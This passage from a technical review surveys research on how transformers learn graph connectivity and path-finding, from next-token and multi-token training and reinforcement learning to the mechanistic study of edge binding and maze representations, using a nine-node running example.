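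*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difference for shortest paths. Models that had to answer directly did very badly on larger graphs, while models that first wrote out a well-structured search generalised well. Training on long depth-first searches that revisited nodes worked better than training on shorter, globally optimal ones, and more confident predictions of the steps were associated with better results. This agrees with the control experiments of Prystawski and colleagues, in which intermediate steps helped only if the model had learned them reliably.

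### How stepwise paths fail, and which ones the model prefers

A stepwise answer can fail through a misstep, where the model writes an edge that is not in the graph, or a planning failure, where the path does not end at the goal. In the running example, A C D E contains a misstep, while A F G H I is a planning failure if the goal is E. Khona and colleagues tracked both errors during training, averaging over three models. Missteps declined first. Planning failures began to decline around the 200th training step, and the model produced correct paths for new pairs only after that.

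The loss may explain why the model learns edges before it learns which nodes lead to a goal. The model can learn the edge A→B from training paths to several goals, but it can learn which nodes lead to E only from paths that end at E. Learning the edges also removes most of the loss, since only the steps at forks remain uncertain.

The choice among valid paths depends on the sampling temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. At temperature 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and higher temperatures make lower-scoring tokens more likely. Khona and colleagues fixed one start and one goal and prompted the model 3,000 times at temperatures from 0 to 3. As the temperature rose, the model produced more distinct paths, but a smaller share of them were valid, meaning that they used only real edges and reached the goal. The number of distinct valid paths was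 highest at an intermediate temperature.

In the hand-built model from *ALPINE* with c = 10, the move from A to B on the way to E is almost certain at temperature 1, but its probability is only about 84 per cent at temperature 3. Every later step carries a similar risk of error. Since this graph has only one path from A to E, the extra diversity consists entirely of errors. In graphs with several routes, a moderate temperature can produce some additional routes before errors dominate.

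The trade-off also depends on how the model was trained. In a later study of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues found that output diversity collapses under a basic policy gradient method, which makes successful sampled paths more likely. Q-learning, which instead learns how valuable each next step is, reduced this problem.

Khona and colleagues also found that, in the random DAG, the model's paths were shorter on average than the actual paths between the same pairs of nodes. They call this a simplicity bias and in places describe it as a preference for the shortest path, but the comparison supports only the claim that the model's paths are shorter than average. Training did not favor short paths, so the bias needs an explanation.

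### Choosing the node closest to the goal

To find one, Khona and colleagues reduced the model to a single layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part. In this model, attention falls mainly on two tokens, the goal and the current node. They then replaced the whole model with a simple rule:

1. Take the value vectors that attention computes for the goal and the current node, and add them.
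2. Compute the inner product of this sum with the embedding of every node. The inner product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.
3. Move to the node with the largest inner product, and repeat.

On 500 pairs that were not in the training data, the rule was correct for 99.8 per cent and the trained model for 99.6 per cent, a difference of one pair. The two produced identical paths for more than 75 per cent of 2,000 pairs. Since both are almost always correct, most of the remaining paths were probably valid alternatives. The rule leaves out the exact attention weights and the current node's own vector in the residual stream, so neither seems to matter much for whether this model reaches its goal.

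If eₖ is the embedding of candidate k, and v(j) and v(i) are the value vectors of the goal j and the current node i, the score of k is

eₖ · (v(j) + v(i)) = eₖ · v(j) + eₖ · v(i).

This is the same additive form as in *ALPINE*, with one term for the goal and one for the current node. In *ALPINE*, the two terms were entries in stored tables of reachability and edges, whereas Khona and colleagues interpret the goal term as a distance. They plotted the inner product between the goal's value vector and the next node's embedding against the average path length between the two nodes. The inner product falls as the distance grows, with a best-fit slope of −0.106, so nodes closer to the goal tend to score higher.

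Khona and colleagues support this interpretation with a heuristic argument about the best possible prediction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next node, given the current node and the goal, depends on whether the current node has an edge to it and how likely the goal is once the path has reached it. Assuming that this likelihood falls exponentially with distance to the goal, its logarithm is minus the distance, up to a constant. The best move is then to the neighbour nearest the goal.

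The short-path bias follows from the fitted line. Suppose the running example had an extra edge from A to D, so that A B C D E and A D E were both valid paths. D is one edge from E, and B is three edges away. On the fitted line, D's inner product with the goal vector is therefore higher than B's by 2 × 0.106, or about 0.21. If D and B score equally well as neighbours of A, the model picks D and takes the shorter path. An ideal table of zeros and ones would give B and D the same score, because both are neighbours of A and can reach E.

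The model's size also suggests that it learns distances rather than a complete table. In the one-layer experiments on a 200-node random DAG, accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly to nearly perfect at a width of about 20. Twenty dimensions are far too few to store an arbitrary 200-by-200 table exactly, though a model can still choose correctly despite many errors in the table, as long as the right node scores highest. The model also differs from the simplified one in *ALPINE*, which has separate matrices for the goal and the current node. The one-layer model of Khona and colleagues has only one value matrix, so a node contributes nearly the same vector in both roles, differing only through its position in the sequence.

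The fitted line is weaker evidence than the success of the rule. A pair with no path between its nodes has no average path length, so the line cannot explain why F scores below B when the goal is E. The model could also produce a downward slope without having worked out any distances beyond its training paths. With the 14 short paths of the running example, the first update in *ALPINE*'s simplified model raises E's goal score most, raises D's less, and lowers B's. The scores already fall with distance because nodes near a goal appear more often on paths that lead to it. A better test would use pairs of nodes that never appear together in training.

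### Distances beyond the training examples

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They point out that the task of Khona and colleagues was comparatively easy for three reasons: the training paths varied in length, so short ones could prepare the model for longer ones; every step on a path contributed to the loss; and test paths overlapped with training paths. Their own task has none of these features.

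The experiments use a path-star graph, in which separate paths, or arms, of equal length lead out from a central node. The running example has two arms, which end at E and I. The model memorises all the edges in both directions. For some of the arms, it also learns to name the first node when given the last. It might learn that the first node for E is B, and then have to answer F for I. No training example contains both F and I, and none shows an intermediate stage of the search. In graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with arms of 6 to 10 edges, transformers trained on 75 per cent of the arms named the first node of the others with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

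The embeddings show how this is possible. The last node of an arm lies closer to the first node of the same arm than to the first nodes of other arms, so the model can choose the neighbour of the centre closest to the goal instead of following edges back one by one. This pattern appeared even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on edges alone, and they could then train those models to choose the first node on new arms. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task. These results support the idea that embeddings can represent distances between nodes that never appeared in the same example, although *ALPINE* found no sign of unobserved reachability in its trained weights.

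Edges alone can provide information about distant nodes because of how powers of the adjacency matrix behave. Higher powers count longer routes and are increasingly dominated by a few of the matrix's eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a very simple two-layer network, trained only on edges, builds its embeddings from a few similar directions. But they cannot yet explain why deeper models learn embeddings that reflect distance instead of a plain table of edges. A table fits the training data equally well, takes up a similar amount of space for sparse graphs, and is easier to learn. On small graphs, the table formed after two training steps, while the distance pattern took about a hundred. Embeddings can also reflect distance when the graph is in the prompt, though Cohen and colleagues found this for edges instead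 of nodes.

Closeness is not the same as reachability. In the running example D and E are neighbours, but only D can reach the other. A direct model that has to say "path" or "no path" therefore needs embeddings that also represent direction. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, describe one way to do this. They give each node k coordinates, chosen so that u can reach v exactly when none of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. Two coordinates are enough for the running example:

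| Node | Coordinates | Node | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | F | (5, 1) |
| B | (1, 5) | G | (6, 2) |
| C | (2, 6) | H | (7, 3) |
| D | (3, 7) | I | (8, 4) |
| E | (4, 8) | | |

From B to E both coordinates rise by 3, so there is a path. From F to E the first coordinate falls from 5 to 4, so there is no path. A direct model that learned these coordinates could tell whether a path exists from any node to any other with two comparisons, however long the path.

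Roy and Saparov trained four-layer models on pairs of nodes labelled "yes" or "no" for connectivity. The models learned well on low-dimensional grids, in which every edge raises one coordinate by one, and less well as the dimension increased. They struggled with graphs of many separate chains. Larger models did better on grids but did not improve as much on separate chains. Predicting the answer directly can therefore work well on some graphs, so the advantage of writing out intermediate nodes should depend on the graph's structure as well as the length of the training paths.

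Roy and Saparov attribute the difficulty with separate chains to such graphs being harder to embed in a few dimensions. But their argument rules out only a single dimension. Two dimensions are enough for any number of chains, because each successive chain can have higher first coordinates and lower second coordinates than all the chains before it. The difficulty is more likely that training does not find such an arrangement.

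### Following sample paths in the prompt

In their second set of experiments, Khona and colleagues had the model memorise ten random DAGs of 100 nodes each. The sample paths in each prompt crossed from one DAG to the next, and the model then had to write a path through the whole chain of DAGs.

In the upper branch of the running example, suppose the model has memorised three pieces, A→B, C→D and the single node E, but not how they connect. One sample path in the prompt, A B C D, shows the edge from B to C, and another, C D E, shows the edge from D to E. When asked for a path from A to E, the model should join the three pieces into A B C D E.

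The trained model did this well, even for orders of subgraphs that it had not seen in training. Khona and colleagues counted an answer as successful only if the path reached the goal and used every connecting edge from the sample paths. Attention patterns suggest that the model treats the nodes at these connections as intermediate goals, though Khona and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. The model could handle up to four subgraphs between the first and the last, the most in its training data, but failed on longer chains.

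Khona and colleagues also gave the model conflicting sample paths. Two chains had the same first and last subgraphs but passed through different ones in between. Both led to the goal, and the model usually reached it, following the chain that came first in the prompt much more often than the other.

They expected the limit on length to apply to stepwise reasoning in general. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a model that takes intermediate steps without writing them out, by running the same layers repeatedly before it answers. The model learned to decide whether one node could reach another by training on paths of one to five edges, with five to eight repetitions. In tests with paths of up to 12 edges, the model had a sharp limit on the distances it could handle, but this limit shifted with the number of repetitions, even outside the range used in training. The task was easier in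 one respect, because the model only had to answer yes or no rather than write a path through every required connection. Still, the result suggests that a limit on length can come from how many steps a model can take, and not only from the longest example in its training data.

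## Why models fail to join path segments they have seen only separately

If B leads to C and C leads to E, then B leads to E. The models in *ALPINE* often miss such connections when no single training path contains them, even though the models have stored every edge involved. Khona and colleagues' models sometimes do join separate paths, so the failure is not inevitable.

### How far a pair lies beyond the training paths

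Wang and colleagues grade each test pair by its distance from observed reachability and call the grade the pair's degree. It is unrelated to node degree, the number of edges at a node. A start s and a goal t have

- degree 0 if s appears after the start node on a training path that ends at t;
- degree 1 if they do not have degree 0, but an edge leads from s to a node that has degree 0 with t;
- degree 2 if they have neither of these degrees, but an edge leads from s to a node that has degree 1 with t;
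- degree 3 or more in all other cases.

Suppose again that a model trains on all the paths of one or two edges in the running example, so it has observed only D and E as leading to E. The table shows what the simplified model from *ALPINE* does for each start if every 1 in its two stored tables has the same large weight.

| Start | Degree with goal E | Highest-scoring next tokens | Chance of a valid path to E |
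|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | E | Nearly 1 |
| C | 1 | D | Nearly 1 |
| B | 2 | C, D, E, end-of-line marker | 1 in 4 |
| A | 3 or more | B, F, D, E, end-of-line marker | 1 in 20 |

At A, the neighbours B and F tie with D and E, which appear on training paths to E but are not neighbours of A. If edges had larger weights than goal entries, the model would avoid D and E, choose randomly between B and F, and reach E half the time. From B it would always succeed, because B has only one outgoing edge. When nodes have more outgoing edges, success therefore depends on how reliably the model follows real edges and how many of those edges lead to the goal.

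### Accuracy by degree

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was in most cases much lower for degree 2 and above than for degrees 0 and 1, even in models with six layers and six heads. Zhong and colleagues summarise those accuracies as over 90 per cent for degrees 0 and 1 and about 60 per cent for degree 2.

Zhong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one-layer, one-head models of width 120 on random DAGs of 100 nodes. The training data included every edge as its own path, plus 20 sampled paths for each of 10 per cent of the connected pairs. Average accuracy was 92.6 per cent for degree 0, 86.6 for degree 1, 63.8 for degree 2 and 30.8 for degree 3 or more. Accuracy over all test paths was still 89.3 per cent because most pairs had a low degree, so a good overall score can hide failure on most of the hardest pairs.

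The drop seems to occur because the models have not learned which unobserved pairs are reachable. In the goal tables that Wang and colleagues extracted from one-layer models, reachable but unobserved pairs had almost the same average weight as unreachable ones. Lack of capacity does not explain the drop. When Zhong and colleagues increased the width from 120 to 320 on 300-node graphs, degree-2 accuracy stayed at about 56 per cent, and extra layers and heads helped only marginally.

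That comparison covers only one-layer models, and an average could hide a few entries that training raised. A deeper model could combine several stored facts in successive layers without holding the result in one table. The accuracy figures suggest that six-layer models rarely do this, but they don't explain why. Some of the successes at high degrees are probably luck, since nodes in these random DAGs have about five outgoing edges on average and several of those edges may lead to the goal.

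### Does the training loss rule out the inference?

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the training loss. This loss rises when a model departs from the training frequencies to favour a node whose path to the goal it has deduced but not seen in training. They conclude that a transformer trained with this loss cannot learn transitive reachability.

But the argument applies only to combinations of current node and goal that occur in training. Wang and colleagues describe the optimum more precisely in their later paper on reinforcement learning, where they assume that the scores can be any function of the current node and the goal but depend on nothing else. Under this assumption, predictions for combinations that don't occur in training don't affect the loss, so the optimum leaves them undetermined. None of the 14 training paths contains A as the current node with E as the goal, so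 a model could choose either B or F there without increasing the loss.

The loss does penalise the inference when training shows one route and omits another. Suppose the example had an extra edge from F to D, and training included the path A F D E but never A B C D E. At A with goal E, the loss is lowest when the model gives F all the probability, so giving any to B would raise it. However, the model can still reach E without the inference, because F is a correct first step.

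Wⱽ(E,B) affects the score of B whenever the goal is E, so raising it to help at A also makes B more likely at C and D, where B never comes next. The model can cancel this side effect by lowering Wᴹ(C,B) and Wᴹ(D,B), and it can do the same at E. In the running example, the simplified model could therefore store all of *R* without a higher training loss.

The result at A therefore depends on how gradient descent moves the weights, not on which weights would be best. In the simplified model, the first update lowers the entries for B and F in row E by the same amount, even though only B can reach E. Later updates may make the two entries differ, but the loss does not require them to differ in the right direction.

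In a real transformer, all the entries for a node depend on its learned embedding, so training on one pair can change the scores for another. If E's embedding came to resemble D's, C's score as a step towards E would rise because C is already a step towards D. A model with fewer dimensions than nodes cannot set every entry independently, so some spillover is unavoidable. The loss argument does not settle whether this helps the model join segments. Next-token models did equally badly on 300-node graphs at widths of 120 and 320, so a small width is evidently not enough by itself.

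### Why Khona and colleagues' models seem to do better

Besides the model that combined pieces of several training paths, Khona and colleagues trained a one-layer model that was almost always correct on new pairs. The choice of training paths may explain much of its success. Khona and colleagues included every path between 20 per cent of the connected pairs, whereas Zhong and colleagues sampled 20 paths for each of 10 per cent of the pairs. Together, all the paths from a start to a goal pass through every node between them, so each training pair adds all of those nodes to observed reachability for its goal. In a random DAG with about five outgoing edges per node, this probably leaves few pairs of degree 2 or more. If the one-layer model was also trained on this data, its high accuracy is weak evidence that it can join paths.

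The layered DAG was a stricter test because every test pair required a step beyond observed reachability. Pairs Δ layers apart, the shortest distance tested, have degree 2, and more distant pairs have degree 3 or more. But on this test Khona and colleagues scored only the final "path" or "no path", while Wang and colleagues required a complete, valid path. Nodes in the layered DAG also have only one or two outgoing edges on average, so a model that follows edges regardless of the goal has fewer chances to go wrong.

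The models also differ in width. The one-layer model of Khona and colleagues needed only about 20 dimensions, too few to store a separate number for each pair. Learning about one pair is therefore more likely to help it with others than in the wider models of Wang and colleagues.

Neither paper tests its models on the other's task. Zhong and colleagues sort their results by degree, but they keep the format of *ALPINE*, so their results do not explain why the two papers differ. A direct test would sort Khona and colleagues' pairs by degree and count only complete, valid paths.

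### When models learn relations they have not seen

Roy and Saparov found that models generalised better when trained on labelled pairs of nodes instead of paths. If the training data includes "yes" for A–C and C–E but omits A–E, the model has to infer the answer for A–E from the other two. Their experiments covered grids of one to five dimensions and graphs made of 1 to 20 separate chains, with up to 800 nodes and embeddings of 32 to 1,024 dimensions. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

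The task became harder with more grid dimensions or more separate chains. But as the number of nodes grew, performance held steady on two-dimensional grids and improved on ten separate chains. On high-dimensional grids and graphs with many chains, a larger graph helped more than a larger model.

This may be because larger graphs provide more evidence about each node. When the nodes are split into ten chains, each node shares its chain with only four others in a 50-node graph but with 79 in an 800-node graph, so the training pairs constrain its position much more tightly in the larger graph.

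Roy and Saparov use cross-entropy, the same type of loss as *ALPINE*, so this loss does not in itself prevent transitive inference. But in their training data, a "no" label always means that no path exists, and a pair left out of training adds nothing to the loss. In *ALPINE*'s path data, every node other than the actual next one counts as wrong at that step, so training lowers B's score on paths to E even though B leads there. Roy and Saparov's data are easier to learn from, but the model learns only whether a path exists, not which edges to follow.

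Even a loss that penalises every non-neighbour can leave room for unseen relations, as the models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues show. They distinguish two ways of memorising edges. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and a separate matrix W records which pairs belong together. With Φ(u) for the embedding of node u, the score of v after u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges from a to b.

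If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, this score is high only for edges. To get from the end of a path back to its first node, the model must look up one predecessor after another. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning this without training on the intermediate steps should take time exponential in the path's length, because almost every wrong combination of lookups has an equally bad loss, so the gradient gives little indication of how to improve.

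In geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the positions of the embeddings carry the information. The undirected version of the running example shows how edges alone can produce useful positions. Its graph Laplacian is the matrix with the number of edges at each node on the diagonal, minus the adjacency matrix. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue above zero gives neighbouring nodes similar values:

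| E | D | C | B | A | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.866 | 0.643 | 0.342 | 0 | −0.342 | −0.643 | −0.866 | −0.985 |

The product of E's and B's values is 0.337, and the product of E's and F's is −0.337. A model at A with goal E could therefore correctly choose B, even though the calculation used only the eight edges and no paths longer than one edge.

The two-layer networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, which have no separate matrix for associations, relied on a few such eigenvectors. They did so even when trained without regularisation and with more embedding dimensions than the graph had nodes, so a shortage of space cannot be the cause. The geometry in transformers was less orderly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix this geometry with associative memory, which would fit models that succeed on some unseen pairs and fail on others.

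This kind of memory has limits for directed graphs. On large path-star graphs, training on every edge in both directions was critical, whereas the paths in *ALPINE* follow edges only forwards. Closeness can also mislead a model. If A and E both had edges to an extra node J, J would lie close to E, and a model at A might choose J even though no path leads from J to E. The geometry is also sometimes hard to use, because some models place neighbours far apart and nodes two edges apart close together. Recovering the longer distances may then take a separate probe.

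### Predicting more than one node ahead

Multi-token prediction changes the training signal by asking the model for later nodes as well as the next one. Zhong and colleagues add this to the simplified model from *ALPINE* as follows:

1. The model computes its usual score for each possible next node k, given current node i and goal j: Wᴹ(i,k) + Wⱽ(j,k).
2. An additional matrix, T, called the transfer layer, converts these into scores for the node after next. The score of k′ is the sum over all k of [Wᴹ(i,k) + Wⱽ(j,k)] T(k,k′).
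3. Training minimises the sum of the losses for the two predictions.
4. At test time the model again predicts only the next node, without T.

To predict the second node from the first, T has to learn which nodes follow which, so it comes to resemble the adjacency matrix. It then affects what the goal table learns. If P̂ is the model's probability for the node after next and P its training frequency, the gradient of the additional loss is

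∂ℓ₂/∂Wⱽ(j,k) = Σ N(i,j) [P̂(k′ | i,j) − P(k′ | i,j)] T(k,k′),

summed over all i and k′. When the model underestimates k′, Wⱽ(j,k) tends to rise for every k with an edge to k′, including nodes that never appeared on a path to j.

Suppose the running example had an extra edge from H to E, and training showed it only as the single-edge path H→E. Because H is the start of that path, next-token training does not raise the entry for H in row E of Wⱽ. On the path C→D→E, however, the node after next at C is E, and T records that both D and H lead to E. The additional loss therefore raises the entries for both D and H in row E, joining an edge from one training path to the end of another.

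The same step also introduces an error by raising D and H in row C of Wᴹ, although no edge runs from C to H. Zhong and colleagues found that this error was small in the simplified model. With T fixed to the true adjacency matrix, real edges had an average weight of 1.90 in Wᴹ, compared with 0.16 for the false edges that the theory predicts. In Wⱽ, observed pairs averaged 0.63, and the unobserved pairs that the model can learn from the additional loss averaged 0.34. All other entries averaged about zero.

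If T contained exactly the graph's edges and the loss counted only predictions made along the path, this mechanism would not help in the original running example. Each node in that example has at most one incoming edge, so the only node that leads to the second step is the one already on the training path. Predicting two nodes ahead adds only one edge to what appeared in training, and only where paths meet. In practice, a learned T also contains some longer connections, which can add more correct pairs.

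Zhong and colleagues improve the method by adding the embedding of the true next node to the transfer layer's input during training. The layer then learns from the correct node even when the model's prediction is poor. They also replace the matrix T with a small transformer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the 100-node graphs.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or more |
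|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two nodes, true next node added | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Two nodes, true next node added, six-layer transfer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
| Three nodes, true next node added, six-layer transfer | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

The gains are largest for the hardest pairs. They come from better training, since the model used at test time is no larger. The best versions still fail on more than half of the pairs of degree 3 or more.

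The method also needs a wide enough model. On 300-node graphs with a width of 120, predicting two nodes lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56.2 to 50.1 per cent, and adding the true next node raised it only to 53.8. At a width of 320, the version with the true next node reached 65.3 per cent, compared with 55.9 for next-token training. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the two training signals conflict when a model has fewer dimensions than nodes.

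### Learning from the model's own attempts

In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues suggested training for path accuracy instead of next-token prediction. Their later study does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for paths it generates itself. The experiments start from one-layer models already trained on paths between about 20 per cent of the node pairs in a 100-node graph.

The simplest method is policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues prove that its loss equals the supervised loss on the correct paths that the model has just produced. The method can therefore discover missing relations by trial, though it does not deduce them. If the model from the table above repeatedly attempts a path from A to E, about one attempt in 20 will be A B C D E. Training on that path raises the entries for B and C in row E, and B's entry then exceeds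 F's. However, the model must produce a correct path before it can learn from it, and on a route with ten two-way forks, a model that guessed at every fork would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

In the experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs, whereas further supervised training reduced it. But policy gradient also reduced the diversity of the model's paths. Without a correction, the model eventually produced only one path per pair, and accuracy on new pairs fell again. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserves more paths but limits how much the model can learn.

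Q-learning comes closer to deducing reachability. It trains the score of each step to equal the immediate reward plus the best score available after that step. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for moving to the goal and subtract 1 for any move that is not an edge. With goal E, the scores build up backward:

- D→E earns 1 and ends the path, so its score becomes 1.
- C→D earns nothing immediately, but the best next step is worth 1, so its score also becomes 1.
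- The same reasoning then gives B→C and A→B a score of 1.
- A→F ends up at 0. From F, the model can get to E only by making an invalid move at some point, which cancels the reward for arriving.

In general, the score of a move from i to k with goal j approaches *A*(i,k) + *R*(j,k) − 1. From node A with goal E, this limit is 1 for a move to B, 0 for F, C, D and E, and −1 for G, H and I. In this analysis, Q-learning recovers the full reachability matrix, including pairs not seen in any training path, while supervised training does not.

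The guarantee requires every combination of goal, current node and next node to keep occurring during training, and a graph of 100 nodes has a million of them. The reward also requires a checker that knows every edge. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete valid paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the scores no longer distinguished real edges from invalid jumps.

With step-by-step rewards, Q-learning was significantly more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient. It also raised the weights of some rare edges in the edge table for Blocksworld, which supervised training had left low even though every edge appeared in the data. But Wang and colleagues do not break down accuracy on new pairs by degree, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from joining separate paths.

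## How a model reads a graph from its prompt

When the graph is in the prompt, the weights hold none of its edges, so the model has to read them from the prompt. The edges A→B and B→C are written as six tokens: A, B, a marker, B, C and the same marker again. At first, the vector at each position describes only its own token, so the vector for A doesn't connect it to B. Averaging the vectors over the whole prompt would not show which nodes are connected, because A→B and C→D consist of the same tokens as A→D and C→B. Before it can search, the model has to bind each edge, which means combining information about its two ends in one vector.

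### Copying from the previous token

Ma and Sojoudi construct weights that do this in a single layer. Their prompt has almost the same format as the one in *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025). It lists every edge as source, target and edge marker, and then gives the goal, a marker that opens the reasoning, and the start node. The model writes its nodes after that.

Each vector has four blocks, each with one coordinate per node, plus a constant and two coordinates for the position. The goal and the nodes in the edge list begin in block 4. The start node and the nodes that the model writes begin in block 1. Blocks 2 and 3 are empty until the layer copies the previous token's block 1 into block 2 and its block 4 into block 3. The table shows the result for two edges of the running example, with goal E and start A.

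| Token | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| A, source of A→B | A in block 4 | A in block 4 |
| B, target of A→B | B in block 4 | A in block 3, B in block 4 |
| Edge marker | Nothing | B in block 3 |
| B, source of B→C | B in block 4 | B in block 4 |
| C, target of B→C | C in block 4 | B in block 3, C in block 4 |
| Edge marker | Nothing | C in block 3 |
| E, the goal | E in block 4 | E in block 4 |
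| Reasoning marker | Nothing | E in block 3 |
| A, the start | A in block 1 | A in block 1 |
| B, the first node written | B in block 1 | B in block 1, A in block 2 |

Each target token now holds a whole edge, with the source in block 3 and the target in block 4, so the edge's direction is preserved. To find the edges that leave B, the next layer can attend to tokens with B in block 3 and read C from block 4. The marker after A→B also has B in block 3, but its block 4 is empty, so it adds nothing to the result.

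The layer finds the previous token by position alone. Position i is represented by the point (cos iα, sin iα) on a circle, where α is a small angle. The query at position i is that point rotated back by α and multiplied by a large number β, and the key at position j is the point for j. Their score is β cos((j − i + 1)α), which is highest when j = i − 1.

The running example has eight edges, and a depth-first search that tries F first writes 12 nodes after the start, so the sequence has 40 tokens. For that length, Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives an angle of about 1.1 degrees. The previous token's attention score is only 0.00019β higher than those of the tokens on either side of it, so β has to be about 15,000 for it to receive 90 per cent of the attention.

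The other 10 per cent would leave traces of unrelated nodes in the copy. To remove them, the layer doubles every retrieved number, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. At the target of A→B, the value for node A starts at 0.9 or more and ends at 0.8 or more, while the value for any other node starts at 0.1 at most and ends at zero. If the previous token is a marker, no node's value exceeds 0.1, so the copied block contains only zeros.

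A model could also store an edge at its marker instead of at the target token. Zhu and colleagues prove that attention with standard position encodings can make a chosen type of token attend to the position any fixed number of places before it, even when input length varies. Two heads, one attending one position back and the other two, would bring both ends of an edge to its marker.

### Where trained models store edges

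Training can produce the arrangement that Ma and Sojoudi set by hand. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to one of its leaves. The model wrote the correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

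They then trained linear probes to predict a whole edge from the vector at one of its ends, and measured the F1 score, which combines missed and false answers and equals 1 when there are none. At the target token, the score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the source token, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19. The first layer therefore copies the source to the target, as in the hand-built version. Each node has one token for its role as a source and a different one for its role as a target, which made the task easier because the model did not need to use position to distinguish the two ends of an edge.

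The two-layer models of Cohen and colleagues store edges at the markers instead. In the second layer, some heads attend mainly to the markers of edges that contain the current node, and others to the markers of edges that contain the goal. The table shows the average attention at the first step of paths with at least four nodes, after dividing the values in each example by the highest one.

| Heads in each layer | Edges with the current node | Other edges | Edges with the goal | Other edges |
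|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.284 | 0.865 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.029 | 0.868 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.779 | 0.026 | 0.561 | 0.007 |

Every edge marker enters the network as the same vector, and the edges come in random order, so a second-layer head could hardly pick out the right markers unless the first layer had already written the edges into them. One-layer models fail at the task, which also fits this explanation, since they have no second layer to look the edges up. But Cohen and colleagues chose these heads by inspecting attention patterns and did not intervene on them, so the figures describe the clearest cases.

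### Maps of mazes

A maze is also a graph, with grid cells as nodes and an edge between any two neighbouring cells that have no wall between them. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers a list of these connections and trained them to write the shortest path between two cells. They then tested whether the model's vector at the last token of the prompt, which marks the start of the path, encodes the whole maze. For each side of each cell, they used a linear probe to predict from this vector whether there was a wall.

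Probes on some models were more than 90 per cent accurate. In four out of five of these models, the probes worked best at layer 2, so the map forms early. Part of the accuracy requires no knowledge of the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there. In a six-by-six maze with no loops and no closed-off cells, predicting the outer walls and no others would be right about 65 per cent of the time, well below the probes' accuracy.

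A readable map was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving mazes. Some models did well even though the probes found no map in them. The best model had a map and reached the goal in 99.2 per cent of new six-by-six mazes, but only 84.0 per cent of its paths respected the walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the map became readable at about the time in training when the paths improved most. They regard this as suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map.

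In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked for stronger evidence by studying single connections. They examined two six-layer models. One learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt and solved 96.6 per cent of test mazes. The other solved 94.3 per cent and uses rotary encoding, which brings in position only when attention compares queries with keys.

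Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of the eight heads in the learned-position model and all four heads in the rotary model attend from the semicolon to the cells one and three positions back. This brings information about both ends of the connection to the semicolon's position.

The three heads in the learned-position model divide the grid's cells by colour, as on a chessboard. One attends mainly to the "white" cells and the other two mostly to the "black" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the heads pick up both ends of a connection in whichever order the prompt gives them. The division is less clear late in the prompt. In the example from Spies and colleagues, after position 100 the heads attend five and seven positions back, to the previous connection.

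To see how the semicolon represents a connection, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the rotary model, a single feature almost perfectly indicated whether a given connection was present. The learned-position model used two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all semicolons. Spies and colleagues then replaced individual heads' outputs at a semicolon with each head's average output for mazes without that connection. This weakened the connection's feature, and in the learned-position model the effects followed the same chessboard division. The heads that collect the two cells therefore help create the feature.

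### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues then tested whether the models use these features to choose a path. They switched on the feature for a missing connection at every semicolon, or set the feature for an existing connection to zero, and checked whether the model's path fit the altered maze. They ran 200 examples per connection. The interventions often changed the path as predicted, so the models evidently rely on the stored connections.

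Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence, but the two interventions also differ in strength. Adding a connection writes it at every semicolon in the prompt, whereas removing it normally has an effect at only one, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. After a removal, the two cells' names also remain at their own positions, where later layers could still read them.

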